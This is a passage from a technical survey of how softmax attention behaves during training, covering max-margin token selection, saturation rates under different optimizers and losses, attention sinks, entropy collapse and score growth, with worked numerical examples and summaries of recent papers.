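The shortest solution is $p=(-0.099,\,0.990)$. It gives $C$ a lead of exactly 1 over $A$ and 1.10 over $B$, so $A$ alone determines the direction. As $p$ gets longer in this direction, the attention weights change as follows.

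| Length of $p$ | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.0065 | 0.0040 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.00004 | 0.00002 | 0.99994 |

Suppose $B$ has payoff 0.5 instead of 0. The shortest query that selects $B$ is $(1,0)$, which scores $B$ above $A$ by 1 and above $C$ by 1.1. The second-highest score therefore belongs to $A$, which has a lower payoff than $B$. This makes $B$ locally optimal, so gradient descent can get stuck there even though $C$ has a higher payoff.

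The selected token depends on the starting point. From $p=(0,0)$, the first step points toward $C$. At $p=(R,0)$ with large $R$, nearly all the weight is on $B$. The comparison with $A$ pushes $p$ along $(1,0)$ with a force of about $0.5e^{-R}$, and the comparison with $C$ pushes it along $(-1.1,1)$ with a force of about $0.5e^{-1.1R}$. Following these two forces over time gives a threshold at about $R=24$, above which the head stays on $B$ forever and below which it eventually switches to $C$. From $R=10$, the switch takes roughly 200,000 steps with the straight-line loss and a step size of 1.

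### Trained embeddings with one relevant token

The general theorem is local, so it matters whether training itself provides a good starting point. Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) found a case where it does in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*. They first take one large gradient step on the token embeddings. This adds a multiple of $v$ to each embedding, proportional to how much more often the token occurs in positive than in negative sequences. They then freeze the embeddings and train only $p$, with infinitesimal steps.

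Wu and colleagues assume that each sequence contains exactly one relevant token, which occurs with only one label, and that every other token occurs equally often with both labels. After the first step, the model already roughly selects the relevant tokens, and it keeps doing so because training cannot increase the loss. The length of $p$ grows without bound. If its direction converges, which they also assume, it converges to a max-margin direction that gives each relevant token the highest score in its sequence. Unless a further condition holds, irrelevant tokens can tie for that score, so the limit can be saturated attention that averages over several tokens.

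The proof's size conditions are extreme, requiring embeddings with more than $10^{44}$ entries even for two sequences of two tokens each. They are sufficient conditions, however, and the pattern also appears in ordinary models. When Wu and colleagues trained all the parameters of a two-layer model on IMDB film reviews and Yelp business reviews, words that occurred more often with one label than with the other tended to have higher attention scores.

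### Finding a match and copying its successor

In these models the relevant tokens are the same throughout training. Language models also need to find tokens that are relevant only because of the current context. For example, after "Granny Susie comes tomorrow. I love Granny", a model can find the earlier "Granny" and copy the word after it, "Susie".

Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, turned this into a synthetic task. The context is a series of random Gaussian vectors. The last vector is correlated with an earlier one at an unknown position, and the model has to output the vector that comes right after that earlier one. There are no fixed associations to memorize. The transformers that solved the task had 2 to 32 layers, and all of them used one head that attends to the previous token and a head in a later layer that uses this information to find the vector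 after the match. The loss dropped sharply when these heads formed.

For their proof, Gonon and colleagues simplify the task to exact matches, freeze the first layer and the value matrix, and train only the combined query-key matrix $W$. They use the squared error as the loss, which makes divergence less obvious, because a squared error can reach its minimum at finite weights. They show that with high probability the random data have no finite solution with zero loss. If a run nevertheless drives the loss to zero, and the gradient meets some further conditions late in training, then the direction of $W$ converges to the max-margin solution $\hat W$ and its norm grows like

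$$\|W(\tau)\| \approx \tfrac12\|\hat W\| \log \tau$$

after $\tau$ steps. By definition $\hat W$ gives each match a lead of at least 1, so the smallest lead grows like $\frac12\log\tau$.

Experiments only partly confirmed this. In some configurations, the cosine similarity between $W$ and $\hat W$ stayed between 0.8 and 0.95 until training ended. Gonon and colleagues could not tell whether those runs were converging slowly to the direction of $\hat W$ or converging to a different one.

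### How slowly attention saturates

Let $\varepsilon$ be the attention weight outside the selected token, and $m$ the selected token's lead in score. With $v$ fixed and a constant step size, $m$ grows at a rate proportional to $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $e^{-m}$. Therefore

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} \propto -\varepsilon^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon \propto \frac1t.$$

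With squared-error loss, the prediction error is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so $m$ grows at a rate proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. The leaked weight therefore falls like $1/\sqrt t$, which agrees with the lead growing like $\frac12\log\tau$.

Suppose a head has 1 per cent of its attention weight outside the selected token after 1,000 steps. This share falls to 0.01 per cent at step 100,000 in the first case and at step 10 million in the second. For comparison, the full training run of OPEN-1B took about 85,000 steps. A head can become fairly sharp early in training, but it then approaches full saturation very slowly and never reaches it. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) describes a similar slowdown in a two-layer linear network with a softmax at the output.

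Logarithmic growth is also much slower than the $\sqrt t$ growth of T5's weights. Max-margin selection by plain gradient descent therefore cannot explain the T5 measurements by itself, and the optimizer again seems to matter.

### Other optimizers

The logarithm appears because, with a fixed step size, the updates shrink along with the gradient. Normalized gradient descent divides the gradient by its length, so every update has the same length. Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention*, proved that the norm of the key-query matrix then grows in proportion to $t$. The weight outside the selected token shrinks exponentially, and the error in the matrix's direction falls like $t^{-3/4}$.

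Vasudeva and colleagues' theorem also holds for any initial direction, but it needs stronger assumptions, namely that the tokens are nearly orthogonal, the unselected tokens in each sequence have equal payoffs, and the initial weights are small. When they fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the normalized method trained much faster than ordinary stochastic gradient descent and about as fast as Adam. Adam also rescales gradients, so language models probably train faster than at a logarithmic rate.

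The choice of optimizer can also change the direction. *Watch Your Step* (2026) reviews results showing that methods that take the steepest step under some measure of length favour the largest margin under the same measure. This measure is Euclidean length for gradient descent and the size of the largest entry for sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. An idealized version of Muon is another such method.

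In the three-token example, when only $C$ has a positive payoff, the first entry of the update is always negative and the second always positive. Sign descent therefore moves along $(-1,1)$, whereas gradient descent converges to the direction $(-0.1,1)$. Both queries select $C$ in the training sequence. In a new sequence with keys $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0.5)$, however, gradient descent's query selects the first key and sign descent's selects the second.

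Sign descent can also escape the trap. When $B$ has payoff 0.5 and $p$ starts at $(30,0)$, gradient descent stays on $B$ forever. Sign descent increases $p_2$ at every step, however small the gradient, and with steps of 0.1 per entry it switches to $C$ after about 190 steps. Adam might not escape, because it adds a small constant, often $10^{-8}$, to the denominator of its update, and the gradient at this starting point is about $10^{-14}$. When the constant is much larger than the gradient, Adam behaves like gradient descent.

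Even in linear models, Adam's bias varies with the details of training. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) proves that Adam can converge to the same solution as gradient descent when each step uses one example, although it favours the solution of sign descent when each step uses the full dataset. *Watch Your Step* adds that the learning-rate schedule also affects the bias.

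For attention itself, *Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent* (Julistiono, Tarzanagh and Azizan, 2024) analyses a family of optimizers that measure length by the $\ell_p$ norm, the $p$-th root of the sum of the entries' absolute values raised to the power $p$. Each optimizer converges locally to the max-margin solution under its own norm. The norm of the key-query matrix grows at least logarithmically, and its direction again converges at a roughly logarithmic rate.

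They also trained small transformers to classify film reviews. Across three model sizes, test accuracy was 83.4 to 83.7 per cent with an exponent of 1.1, which favours matrices with few large entries, and 81.1 to 82.2 per cent with gradient descent. In the paper's five example sentences, the head trained with exponent 1.1 focused better on the decisive word in three, and the head trained with gradient descent did so in two. The accuracy difference is clearer evidence than these examples, but it doesn't show that better token selection caused the improvement.

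### Noisy labels, weight decay and ordinary text

The support-vector problem has a solution only if one query, or one key-query matrix, can separate the selected token from the others in every training sequence. According to Julistiono and colleagues, this is almost always possible if the embedding dimension is at least as large as both the number of training sequences and the sequence length minus one. Language models train on far more sequences than they have embedding dimensions, so this result doesn't guarantee a solution for them.

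Noisy labels can make separation impossible. If the same sequence occurs once with each label, each token's contribution to the margin changes sign between the copies, so the best token for one copy is the worst for the other. Suppose a relevant token contributes 4 to the output, a neutral token contributes 0, and the label is positive 90 per cent of the time. The logistic loss is lowest at an output of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, so the best attention weight for the relevant token is 0.55, and a higher weight would increase the loss. Ordinary text is noisy in this way because the same context can have many continuations.

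Weight decay also stops the divergence. Take two tokens whose keys are a distance of 1 apart and whose payoffs differ by 1, and train with plain gradient descent and the straight-line loss. The lead $m$ stops growing when the gradient equals the decay:

$$s(1-s) = \lambda m,$$

where $s$ is the weight on the selected token. With $\lambda=0.01$, the lead ends at 3.3, and 3.5 per cent of the weight stays on the other token. With $\lambda=0.0001$, the lead ends at 7.2 and the remainder is 0.07 per cent. Decay a hundred times weaker thus only about doubles the lead.

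Most of the proofs are also limited to one layer and one head, with keys that stay fixed while the head learns. In a deep network, the earlier layers keep changing the keys, and several heads can each do part of the task. Two trends in a deep model nevertheless match the theory's predictions. Tarzanagh and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 12 heads per layer for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. The classification token's attention concentrated on fewer image patches as the norm of the last layer's key-query matrix grew. The experiment did not test whether the matrix approached a max-margin solution.

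### When attention stops and the output layer keeps growing

When $v$ is fixed, the model can lower the loss only by sharpening attention. If $v$ can also grow, the model can keep lowering a logistic loss without sharpening attention further. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (Huang, Liang and Yang, 2025) analyses a one-layer transformer in which this happens.

The even pairs task is to decide whether the substrings ab and ba together occur an even number of times in a string. Each ab or ba is a change of letter, so the total is even exactly when the first and last letters are equal. The model computes attention from the last position and applies a linear layer to the result.

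In the first phase of training, both layers change quickly. The attention layer learns to favour the first token when it equals the last, and the second token when it doesn't. A linear layer can then separate the two classes by adding the first token's attention weight and subtracting the second's. The theorem guarantees only that the favoured token gets more weight than it would under uniform attention, so the head may still spread much of its attention over other tokens.

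In the second phase, the norm of the linear layer grows at least like $\log t$, while the attention matrix changes by at most a constant. The model divides the attention scores by a large factor $\lambda$, so this change hardly affects the attention weights. The linear layer turns toward the max-margin boundary between the attention outputs. As the layer's norm goes to infinity, the stated bound on its cosine similarity with the max-margin vector $u^*$ tends to $1-1/(72\|u^*\|^2)$ rather than 1. The bound proves close alignment if $\|u^*\|$ is large, but not full convergence.

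The training schedule helps produce this result. Huang and colleagues multiply the attention layer's learning rate by $\lambda$ during the first phase, then remove this factor. They compare the schedule to Adam, whose updates become more like those of gradient descent once gradients are very small. The guarantee also covers only a limited number of steps, which increases with $\lambda$. Experiments with strings of up to 6 letters and $\lambda=2$ showed the same two phases.

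Other training rules can let both layers approach max-margin solutions. Vasudeva and colleagues proved this for normalized gradient descent with decreasing step sizes on data with Gaussian tokens, where the error in the attention layer's direction falls like $1/\log t$. So whether attention saturates depends partly on how quickly the attention scores change relative to the output layer.

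## Joint training of scores and values

Training a transformer changes the values as well as the scores, so a head can lower its loss either by selecting a token or by keeping its attention uniform and making every value more useful. In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) proved for a simple model that training still makes attention converge to a single token.

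### The value-softmax model

The model has a matrix $V$, whose $p$ columns are the values $v_1,\dots,v_p$, and a vector $a$ of $p$ attention scores. Both are free parameters, and there are no queries or keys. The loss depends only on the output $Vs$, where $s=\mathrm{softmax}(a)$ is the vector of attention weights. The model can produce any output with any attention weights, for example by making every value equal to that output.

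In the main case, a fixed vector $\beta$, here of length 1, defines the correct decision. Let $u_i=\beta\cdot v_i$ be the payoff of token $i$ and $\bar u=\sum_i s_iu_i$ the average payoff under the current attention. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-\bar u})$, and its slope with respect to $\bar u$ has size $g=1/(1+e^{\bar u})$. Since $\partial\bar u/\partial v_i=s_i\beta$ and $\partial\bar u/\partial a_i=s_i(u_i-\bar u)$, gradient descent with infinitesimal steps gives

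$$\dot u_i=g\,s_i,\qquad \dot a_i=g\,s_i\,(u_i-\bar u),$$

where the dot means the rate of change over time. Varre and colleagues print both equations with a minus sign, which would make the loss rise, but the derivation in their appendix gives the signs shown here.

A token's value vector becomes more useful for reducing the loss at a rate proportional to the attention the token receives. The token's score rises if its value vector is more useful than average. A token whose value vector is slightly more useful than the others therefore gains more attention, which increases its lead in usefulness.

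*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives the same feedback for a full attention head trained with cross-entropy. In this head, many queries share each value, and the value moves to reduce the errors of the queries that attend to it most. If those queries need different corrections, a single value cannot fully provide them all, which makes specialization harder. In one of the paper's synthetic tasks, a higher learning rate for the values produced focused attention sooner than ordinary gradient descent.

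### Convergence to one token

The theorems assume that all scores start equal and that the initial payoffs all differ. Number the tokens so that $u_1>u_2>\dots>u_p$. Varre and colleagues prove that this order never changes, that the attention weights immediately take the same order, and that the gap between any two payoffs keeps growing. For tokens $i<j$, with $A=\sum_k e^{a_k}$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}(u_i-u_j)=\frac gA\,(e^{a_i}-e^{a_j}),\qquad \frac{d}{dt}(e^{-a_j}-e^{-a_i})=\frac gA\,(u_i-u_j).$$

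Each gap makes the other grow, so neither can return to zero.

They also prove that the loss goes to zero and the first token's weight goes to 1. If $\delta$ is the smallest initial gap between payoffs, the other weights satisfy

$$\frac{s_j}{s_1}\le\frac{1}{1+\frac{\delta}{p}\int_0^t g\,dt'}.$$

The integral grows only like $\log t$. A further lemma gives a rate of $1/\log^2 t$ for $s_j$, which also follows from the equations. Late in training, the leading payoff is about $\log t$ and $g$ is about $1/t$, and substituting these gives $s_j\approx 2/(p\log^2 t)$.

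This is far slower than the $1/t$ rate for fixed values. As the winning token's value contributes more to the correct prediction, the loss falls and the gradient for the scores shrinks, as also happens with the growing output layer in Huang and colleagues' model.

The strict ordering matters for heads that average. Two tokens that start with exactly equal payoffs and scores stay equal, and if they lead the others, they end with half the weight each. In this model, though, any small difference between them grows until one wins. If the scores also differ slightly at the start, the token with the largest $u_i+a_i$ wins, at least while the differences are small.

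### A run with three tokens

Suppose three tokens have equal scores and initial payoffs of 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Solving the equations numerically gives the following.

| Time $t$ | Attention weights | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.4, 0.2, 0 |
| 10 | 0.42, 0.32, 0.26 | 1.6, 1.2, 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.82, 0.11, 0.07 | 4.6, 2.4, 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.945, 0.032, 0.023 | 7.1, 2.6, 1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.990, 0.006, 0.004 | 13.9, 2.7, 2.0 |

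By $t=10$ the loss has fallen from 0.60 to 0.24, although attention is still fairly even. Attention concentrates mostly between $t=10$ and $t=100$, and then almost stops changing. The other tokens' combined weight would take until about $t=10^{17}$ to fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

The loss would go to zero even without this concentration. If the scores stayed at zero, all three payoffs would grow together, and the loss would be about $3\times10^{-6}$ at $t=10^6$ instead of $10^{-6}$. Concentration only speeds up learning, because training the values raises $\bar u$ at the rate $g\sum_i s_i^2$. The sum is 1/3 for uniform attention and 1 when one token has all the weight.

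### Squared error, other normalizations and linear networks

With squared error, the gradient vanishes once the output matches the target vector. Varre and colleagues start from zero values and strictly ordered scores. From there, the equations keep the same form, except that $g$ falls exponentially, so attention stops changing before it saturates. Since $g$ sets only the speed, the three-token example follows the same path as before if its initial values point along a target of length 1. It stops at weights of about 0.39, 0.33 and 0.28. A target 5.9 times as long would take the first weight to 0.92, because the values have to grow for longer.

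Slow convergence also makes attention sparser. In simulations by Varre and colleagues, this happened when the regression problem was ill-conditioned, meaning that gradient descent learns some directions of the target much more slowly than others. Attention also concentrated when the loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, though less than it did in classification.

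They then replaced softmax with other rules of the form $f(a_i)/\sum_j f(a_j)$. Any increasing $f$ still preserves the order of the tokens, but how far attention concentrates depends on $f$. In simulations with the logistic loss, attention concentrated on a single token with $f(x)=x^2$ but not with $f(x)=x$. It also didn't concentrate on a single token when a sigmoid was applied to each score separately, without normalization. Raising one token's weight then doesn't lower the others, so every token with a positive payoff can gain weight.

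Replacing softmax with the identity turns the model into a two-layer linear network, with $\dot u=g\,a$ and $\dot a=g\,u$. The vector $u+a$ then grows without changing direction, while $u-a$ shrinks. If the three tokens start with weights of 1/3 and the same payoffs as before, their final shares are 0.46, 0.33 and 0.21. In both models $V$ approaches a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all multiples of a single vector. The columns stay in fixed proportions in the linear network, whereas with softmax one column outgrows the others.

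### How data affect the timing

In the value-softmax model, the tokens differ only in their starting payoffs. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which only one token is relevant, and measures how the data affect the time a model takes to find it. The input is a sequence of $T$ random vectors with $d$ entries each, and the target is a fixed linear function of the last vector. The paper's simplest model has one free score per position and one weight matrix.

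Attention starts out uniform, so in a sequence of $T$ tokens, the relevant token initially contributes only $1/T$ of the average. The value matrix learns slowly because the other tokens dilute this token's signal, and the scores get no useful gradient until the matrix has begun to learn. The loss therefore stays nearly flat for a while, then drops sharply once progress in the scores and progress in the matrix speed each other up. Near the start, both grow at a rate of $1/(\sqrt d\,T)$, where $d$ is the vector dimension, so longer sequences and larger vectors prolong the plateau.

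Zucchet and colleagues fitted power laws to the length of the plateau, including the effect of repeating the relevant token $B$ times in a sequence.

| Model and task | Length of the plateau |
|---|---|
| Simplest model, one relevant token | $1.51\,T^{0.99}d^{0.49}B^{-0.99}$ |
| Two-layer transformer, one relevant token | $0.76\,T^{0.80}d^{1.29}B^{-0.80}$ |
| Transformer, associative recall | $0.55\,N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}$ |

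For the two-layer transformer, doubling the sequence length makes the plateau about 1.7 times as long, and doubling the dimension makes it about 2.4 times as long. These factors depend on the architecture, the task and the optimizer. Training with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam made the plateau much longer.

In associative recall, the model reads $N_{\text{pairs}}$ pairs of symbols, drawn from a vocabulary of $N_{\text{tokens}}$, and then gives the partner of one of the symbols. Transformers usually solve it with the same two kinds of head that they use for Gonon and colleagues' match-and-copy task. Doubling the number of pairs makes the loss plateau almost five times as long. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the plateau grows this fast because the model has to learn two sparse patterns together. Both patterns appeared at the same time, in a single drop of the loss.

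Repetition across sequences also helps. In the simplest model, Zucchet and colleagues replaced the relevant vector with the same special vector in a fraction $q$ of the sequences. The matrix then learns quickly how to treat that vector, which raises the attention to the relevant position and speeds up learning for all other vectors. The theory predicts a plateau proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt d\,T}{\sqrt{q^2d+(1-q)^2}}.$$

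With $d=64$ and $q=1/2$, this is about a quarter of the length without repetition. In associative recall, repetition within a sequence made learning up to 4 times as fast, and repetition across sequences up to twice as fast, even when the test data had no repetition. But too much repetition can teach a shortcut. If the queried symbol occurs several times, the model can answer with that symbol's most frequent partner, but this rule fails when each symbol occurs only once.

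Under squared error, attention keeps sharpening here, whereas it stopped partway in the value-softmax model. The irrelevant tokens change from one sequence to the next, so any weight on them adds noise to the output, and the gradient keeps reducing that weight. According to the equations for the simplest model, the weight eventually falls like $1/\sqrt t$, the same rate as in the match-and-copy analysis by Gonon and colleagues.

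Data can also favour an average over several positions. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers to predict tokens that depend on the previous 12 positions. These positions form three groups of four, which differ in how strongly they affect the next token. All heads first attended to the most influential group. Later one head moved to the second group and another to the third, so that each head covered its own group. The four positions in a group matter equally and contain different tokens, so a head that picked only one would lose information.

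The amount of data determined how many of these patterns the models learned. With only 600 training samples, a model concentrated on the first two groups and gave the third very little weight, even after it had begun to overfit. The groups' relative influence affected the order of learning. When all three were equally influential, the model learned one pattern first and the other two together.

Heads can specialize in stages even when the values are fixed. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) fixed the value matrix to the identity and trained several heads to find one relevant token among noise. The heads first moved together towards the average signal. They separated only after a time that grows with the logarithm of the token dimension.

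### Sparsity from the task and sparsity from softmax

Varre and colleagues tested whether attention becomes sparse even when sparsity offers no advantage on the task, using a task that uniform attention also solves. They divided a vocabulary into four groups. Each sequence contained tokens from only one group, which was its label, so any single token revealed the label. After training, they replaced the token that received the most attention with one from another group. In a softmax model with one layer and one head, this often changed the prediction, although all the other tokens still indicated the original label. The effect weakened as they added heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens.

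This result supports the view that training creates a preference for sparse attention, since models can do the task equally well without it. *Attention sinks* are harder to interpret. These are positions, often the first token, that receive much attention although their content contributes little.

Varre and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences of random tokens that end with a repeat of an earlier pair, so only the last token is predictable. They called a head a sink head if, at the random positions, it put more than 90 per cent of its attention on the first token. They compared softmax with sigmoid, linear and three other attention functions, and tested each alternative with and without normalization. Functions with positive, normalized weights produced more sink heads than functions that lacked normalization or allowed negative weights. Normalization therefore seems to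 matter more than the exponential in softmax.

Whether sinks formed also depended on the task. They formed when the loss also included predictions at the random positions, where the best prediction gives every token the same probability. When Varre and colleagues scored only the final token, most heads duplicated each other and almost no sinks formed, whichever attention function they used.

Softmax attention can't solve some tasks without a sink, however one trains the model. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, considers a head that must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reads a trigger, and zero at every other position. Softmax weights sum to one, so to output zero the head has to attend to something whose value is zero. Ordinary tokens can't all have zero values, because the head needs their contents at the trigger. The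 first token has no content, so its value can be zero. Ran-Milo proves that as the worst-case error of a one-layer model goes to zero, the weight that non-trigger positions place on the first token goes to 1. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one such position.

Attention that applies a ReLU to each score and doesn't normalize the weights can solve the same task with no weight on the first token. In Ran-Milo's experiments, softmax models formed strong sinks and ReLU models formed none. The task and normalization together are therefore enough to explain the sink, without assuming that gradient descent is biased toward it.

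The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-2 that fits this explanation. The sinks disappear when each head has an extra learned key and value. But a head can attend to this extra pair instead of the first token, so attention may not have become more evenly spread.

Varre and colleagues also compared two 7-billion-parameter language models, one with softmax attention and the other with unnormalized sigmoid attention, trained with matching settings and compute. On samples of ordinary text, the softmax model's heads gave a larger share of their total attention to the top token. Ordinary text contains both tokens that a head must find and positions where it has nothing to add, so the comparison can't distinguish a bias of gradient descent from the need to put unused attention somewhere.

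## Runaway attention scores and the methods that limit them

In the models analysed so far, attention approaches full saturation slowly. But developers of large transformers have often found that attention scores grow so fast that training fails. When $W_Q$ and $W_K$ grow together, scores grow with the square of the weights, so steady growth of the two matrices accelerates the growth of the scores.

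### Entropy collapse

In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) measured how widely heads spread their attention, using the entropy of each row of attention weights, $-\sum_j s_j \ln s_j$. This entropy is 0 when one position has all the weight and $\ln T$ when $T$ positions share it equally. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the entropy dipped sharply as the loss oscillated. When they doubled the learning rate, the entropy fell to nearly zero and training diverged. They named this *entropy collapse* and also found it in translation and speech recognition.

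Their theorem gives the lowest entropy that a row can have when the Euclidean length of its score vector is at most $\sigma$:

$$H_{\min} = \ln\bigl(1+(T-1)\beta\bigr) + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{T(T-1)}\,\beta}{1+(T-1)\beta}, \qquad \beta = e^{-\sigma\sqrt{T/(T-1)}}.$$

Entropy reaches this minimum when a row has one high score and $T-1$ equal low ones, which is also the best case behind the spread formula. With 4,000 positions, the entropy can be at most 8.29, and the minimum is 8.15 for $\sigma=5$, 1.70 for $\sigma=10$ and 0.02 for $\sigma=15$. Tripling the scores can therefore take a head from almost even attention to almost complete concentration on one position.

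To connect this to the weights, Zhai and colleagues bound $\sigma$ by $\|W_KW_Q^\top\|\,\|XX^\top\|$, where the rows of $X$ are the token vectors and the norms are spectral (the largest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector). This bound is loose. For normalized token vectors the second factor is at least $T$, so with $T = 4{,}000$ tokens the guaranteed minimum is already near zero when $\|W_KW_Q^\top\|$ is 0.004, which randomly initialized weights usually exceed. The theorem shows that collapse requires large scores, but it can't be used to predict when collapse will happen.

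Zhai and colleagues also induced a collapse by suddenly multiplying all attention scores by 10 during a 100-epoch run of a vision transformer. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, the entropy dropped to nearly zero and training became unstable. Factors below about 6 at the same epoch caused only a temporary drop in entropy. When they multiplied the scores by 10 at epoch 50, the entropy dropped less, and the model recovered but ended with lower accuracy than an undisturbed run.

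In the unstable runs, the curvature of the loss exceeded $38/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Above this threshold, AdamW's steps are expected to overshoot and diverge.

Sharp attention can make training unstable even though the derivative of softmax vanishes when one position has all the weight. Zhai and colleagues saw high gradient norms during collapse. An example with two competing keys shows how both can be true. If their scores differ by $cg$, where $c$ is the scale of the scores and $g$ is the gap before scaling, the first key's weight is $1/(1+e^{-cg})$. As a function of $g$, this weight has a slope of up to $c/4$ and a curvature of up to about $0.1c^2$, both near a tie. Multiplying the scores by 10 makes the function flatter almost everywhere, but 10 times as steep and up to 100 times as curved near a tie. A small update to the model's parameters can then switch the head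 from one key to the other.

Multiplying the scores changes both the entropy and the gradients that reach the queries and keys, so the intervention doesn't isolate entropy as the cause. Zhai and colleagues leave the causal question open.

### Score growth in small models

Earlier in 2023, Dehghani and colleagues had found runaway scores in a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, a size few researchers could afford to study. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced the problem in small language models by raising the learning rate to as high as 0.3. Larger models diverged at lower learning rates. Normalizing the queries and keys prevented the divergence, and a model with 1.2 billion parameters then trained successfully even at 0.3.

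In experiments by Wortsman and colleagues, every run whose largest attention score exceeded about 10,000 diverged. They used the scores of smaller models at step 2,000 to predict that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would cross this level at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained it, it diverged, and its largest score was close to the prediction. They also set the largest score directly in a model with 10 million parameters. Its loss began to worsen at a score of about 1,000. At 10,000, the loss was higher than that of a model with no attention or feedforward layers, which can only predict each token from the one before it.

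Attention heads can be very sharp at scores far below those at which these runs failed. A spread of 12.9 is enough to put 99 per cent of the weight on one of 4,000 keys.

Two further findings make score growth weak evidence that training favors sharp attention. The scores grew because queries and keys became longer, while their alignment did not increase. The scores also grew in a variant of attention that applies a function to each score separately instead of using softmax. Wortsman and colleagues suggest that the scores grow because they depend quadratically on the size of the weights.

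### Sharp attention on the wrong tokens

Fast sharpening can also harm a model whose training never diverges. Zhu and colleagues studied this in 20-layer decoders with 270 million parameters, trained on 2.5 billion tokens. They hypothesized that upper layers settle into sharp attention patterns while lower layers are still changing the token vectors those patterns depend on.

To test it, they cut the learning rate of the query and key matrices in the upper ten layers to a quarter. They restored it once the lower layers had begun to attend to earlier copies of the current token, typically after about 4 per cent of training. Average perplexity over three runs fell from 26.80 to 26.30, and the model needed 13 per cent fewer tokens to match the final loss of ordinary training. In a model with 700 million parameters, perplexity fell from 18.23 to 18.10. Halving the learning rate of all parameters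 raised the smaller model's perplexity to 31.4.

The ordinary model also came to depend on its upper-layer attention very early. When Zhu and colleagues set the upper queries and keys to zero after 3 per cent of training, which makes attention uniform, perplexity rose by 82, compared with 0.35 in the model with the slower start. At the end of training, the increases were 146 and 17 respectively.

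At the 3 per cent mark, the entropy in the upper layers was 0.62 in the ordinary model and 0.97 in the modified one. These values appear to be fractions of the maximum entropy. If so, 0.62 corresponds to attention spread evenly over about 70 of 1,024 positions, which is much sharper than uniform attention but far from selecting a single token.

Low entropy seems to be only part of the problem. Penalizing entropy below 0.80 raised early entropy to 0.80 but lowered perplexity by only 0.06. Halving the upper layers' query and key learning rate produced a similar early entropy, 0.84, and lowered perplexity by 0.38.

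The effect also depends on the feedforward network. Many current models use *gated* feedforward networks, which multiply two projections of each token vector. With two such designs, slowing the upper layers lowered perplexity by only 0.11 and 0.05. Zhu and colleagues attribute the small gains to gated networks adding smaller vectors to the token vectors early in training, which gives the upper layers less unstable input to match. In a LLaMA-style model, which combines gating with other changes, perplexity fell by only 0.02. Premature specialization is therefore probably a smaller problem in current models than in the older GPT design.

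A sharp head can also get stuck on uninformative tokens. Zhao and Du (*Syntax vs. Semantics*, 2026) argue that this delays the learning of long-range dependencies, such as the link between a program variable and its definition. Punctuation and keywords are frequent and easy to learn from, so heads attend to them first. If such a token has nearly all the weight and scores 10 higher than the relevant token, the gradient that could raise the relevant token's score contains a factor of about $e^{-10}$, or 0.00005.

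Zhao and Du trained a three-layer transformer with 64-entry token vectors on short synthetic programs. The model first learned to return the value of a variable, and from step 1,500 it had to add two variables. The last layer initially attended mainly to tokens such as the equals sign and semicolon. Accuracy rose rapidly when attention to the variables overtook attention to these tokens.

The timing fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because all runs used the same random seed and the new task could itself have changed the model's attention. In a separate experiment with four layers, blocking the gradients from syntactic tokens or removing those tokens from the programs sped up learning, while adding noise to the gradients of variable tokens slowed it down. These interventions show that the two kinds of token compete during training, but not that saturated softmax limits learning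 from the relevant tokens. A gradient proportional to a small attention weight is also weak when attention is uniform over many tokens.

Sharper attention helps when it focuses on the relevant tokens. Zhao and Du fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to fill in missing variable names in Python code. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 33.5 to 34.3 per cent. Adding a penalty that encouraged sharp attention without specifying a target raised it to 35.1 per cent. A penalty that pushed the attention score of the variable's definition above those of other tokens raised it to 36.2 per cent.

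### Spectral reparameterization

Zhai and colleagues' remedy, $\sigma$Reparam, replaces every weight matrix $W$ by

$$\widehat W = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma(W)}\,W,$$

where $\sigma(W)$ is now the spectral norm of $W$ and $\gamma$ is a learned number that starts at 1. The new matrix has spectral norm $\gamma$, so an attention score can be at most $\gamma_Q\gamma_K\|x_i\|\|x_j\|/\sqrt{d_k}$. Since training can increase $\gamma$, this is a moving ceiling.

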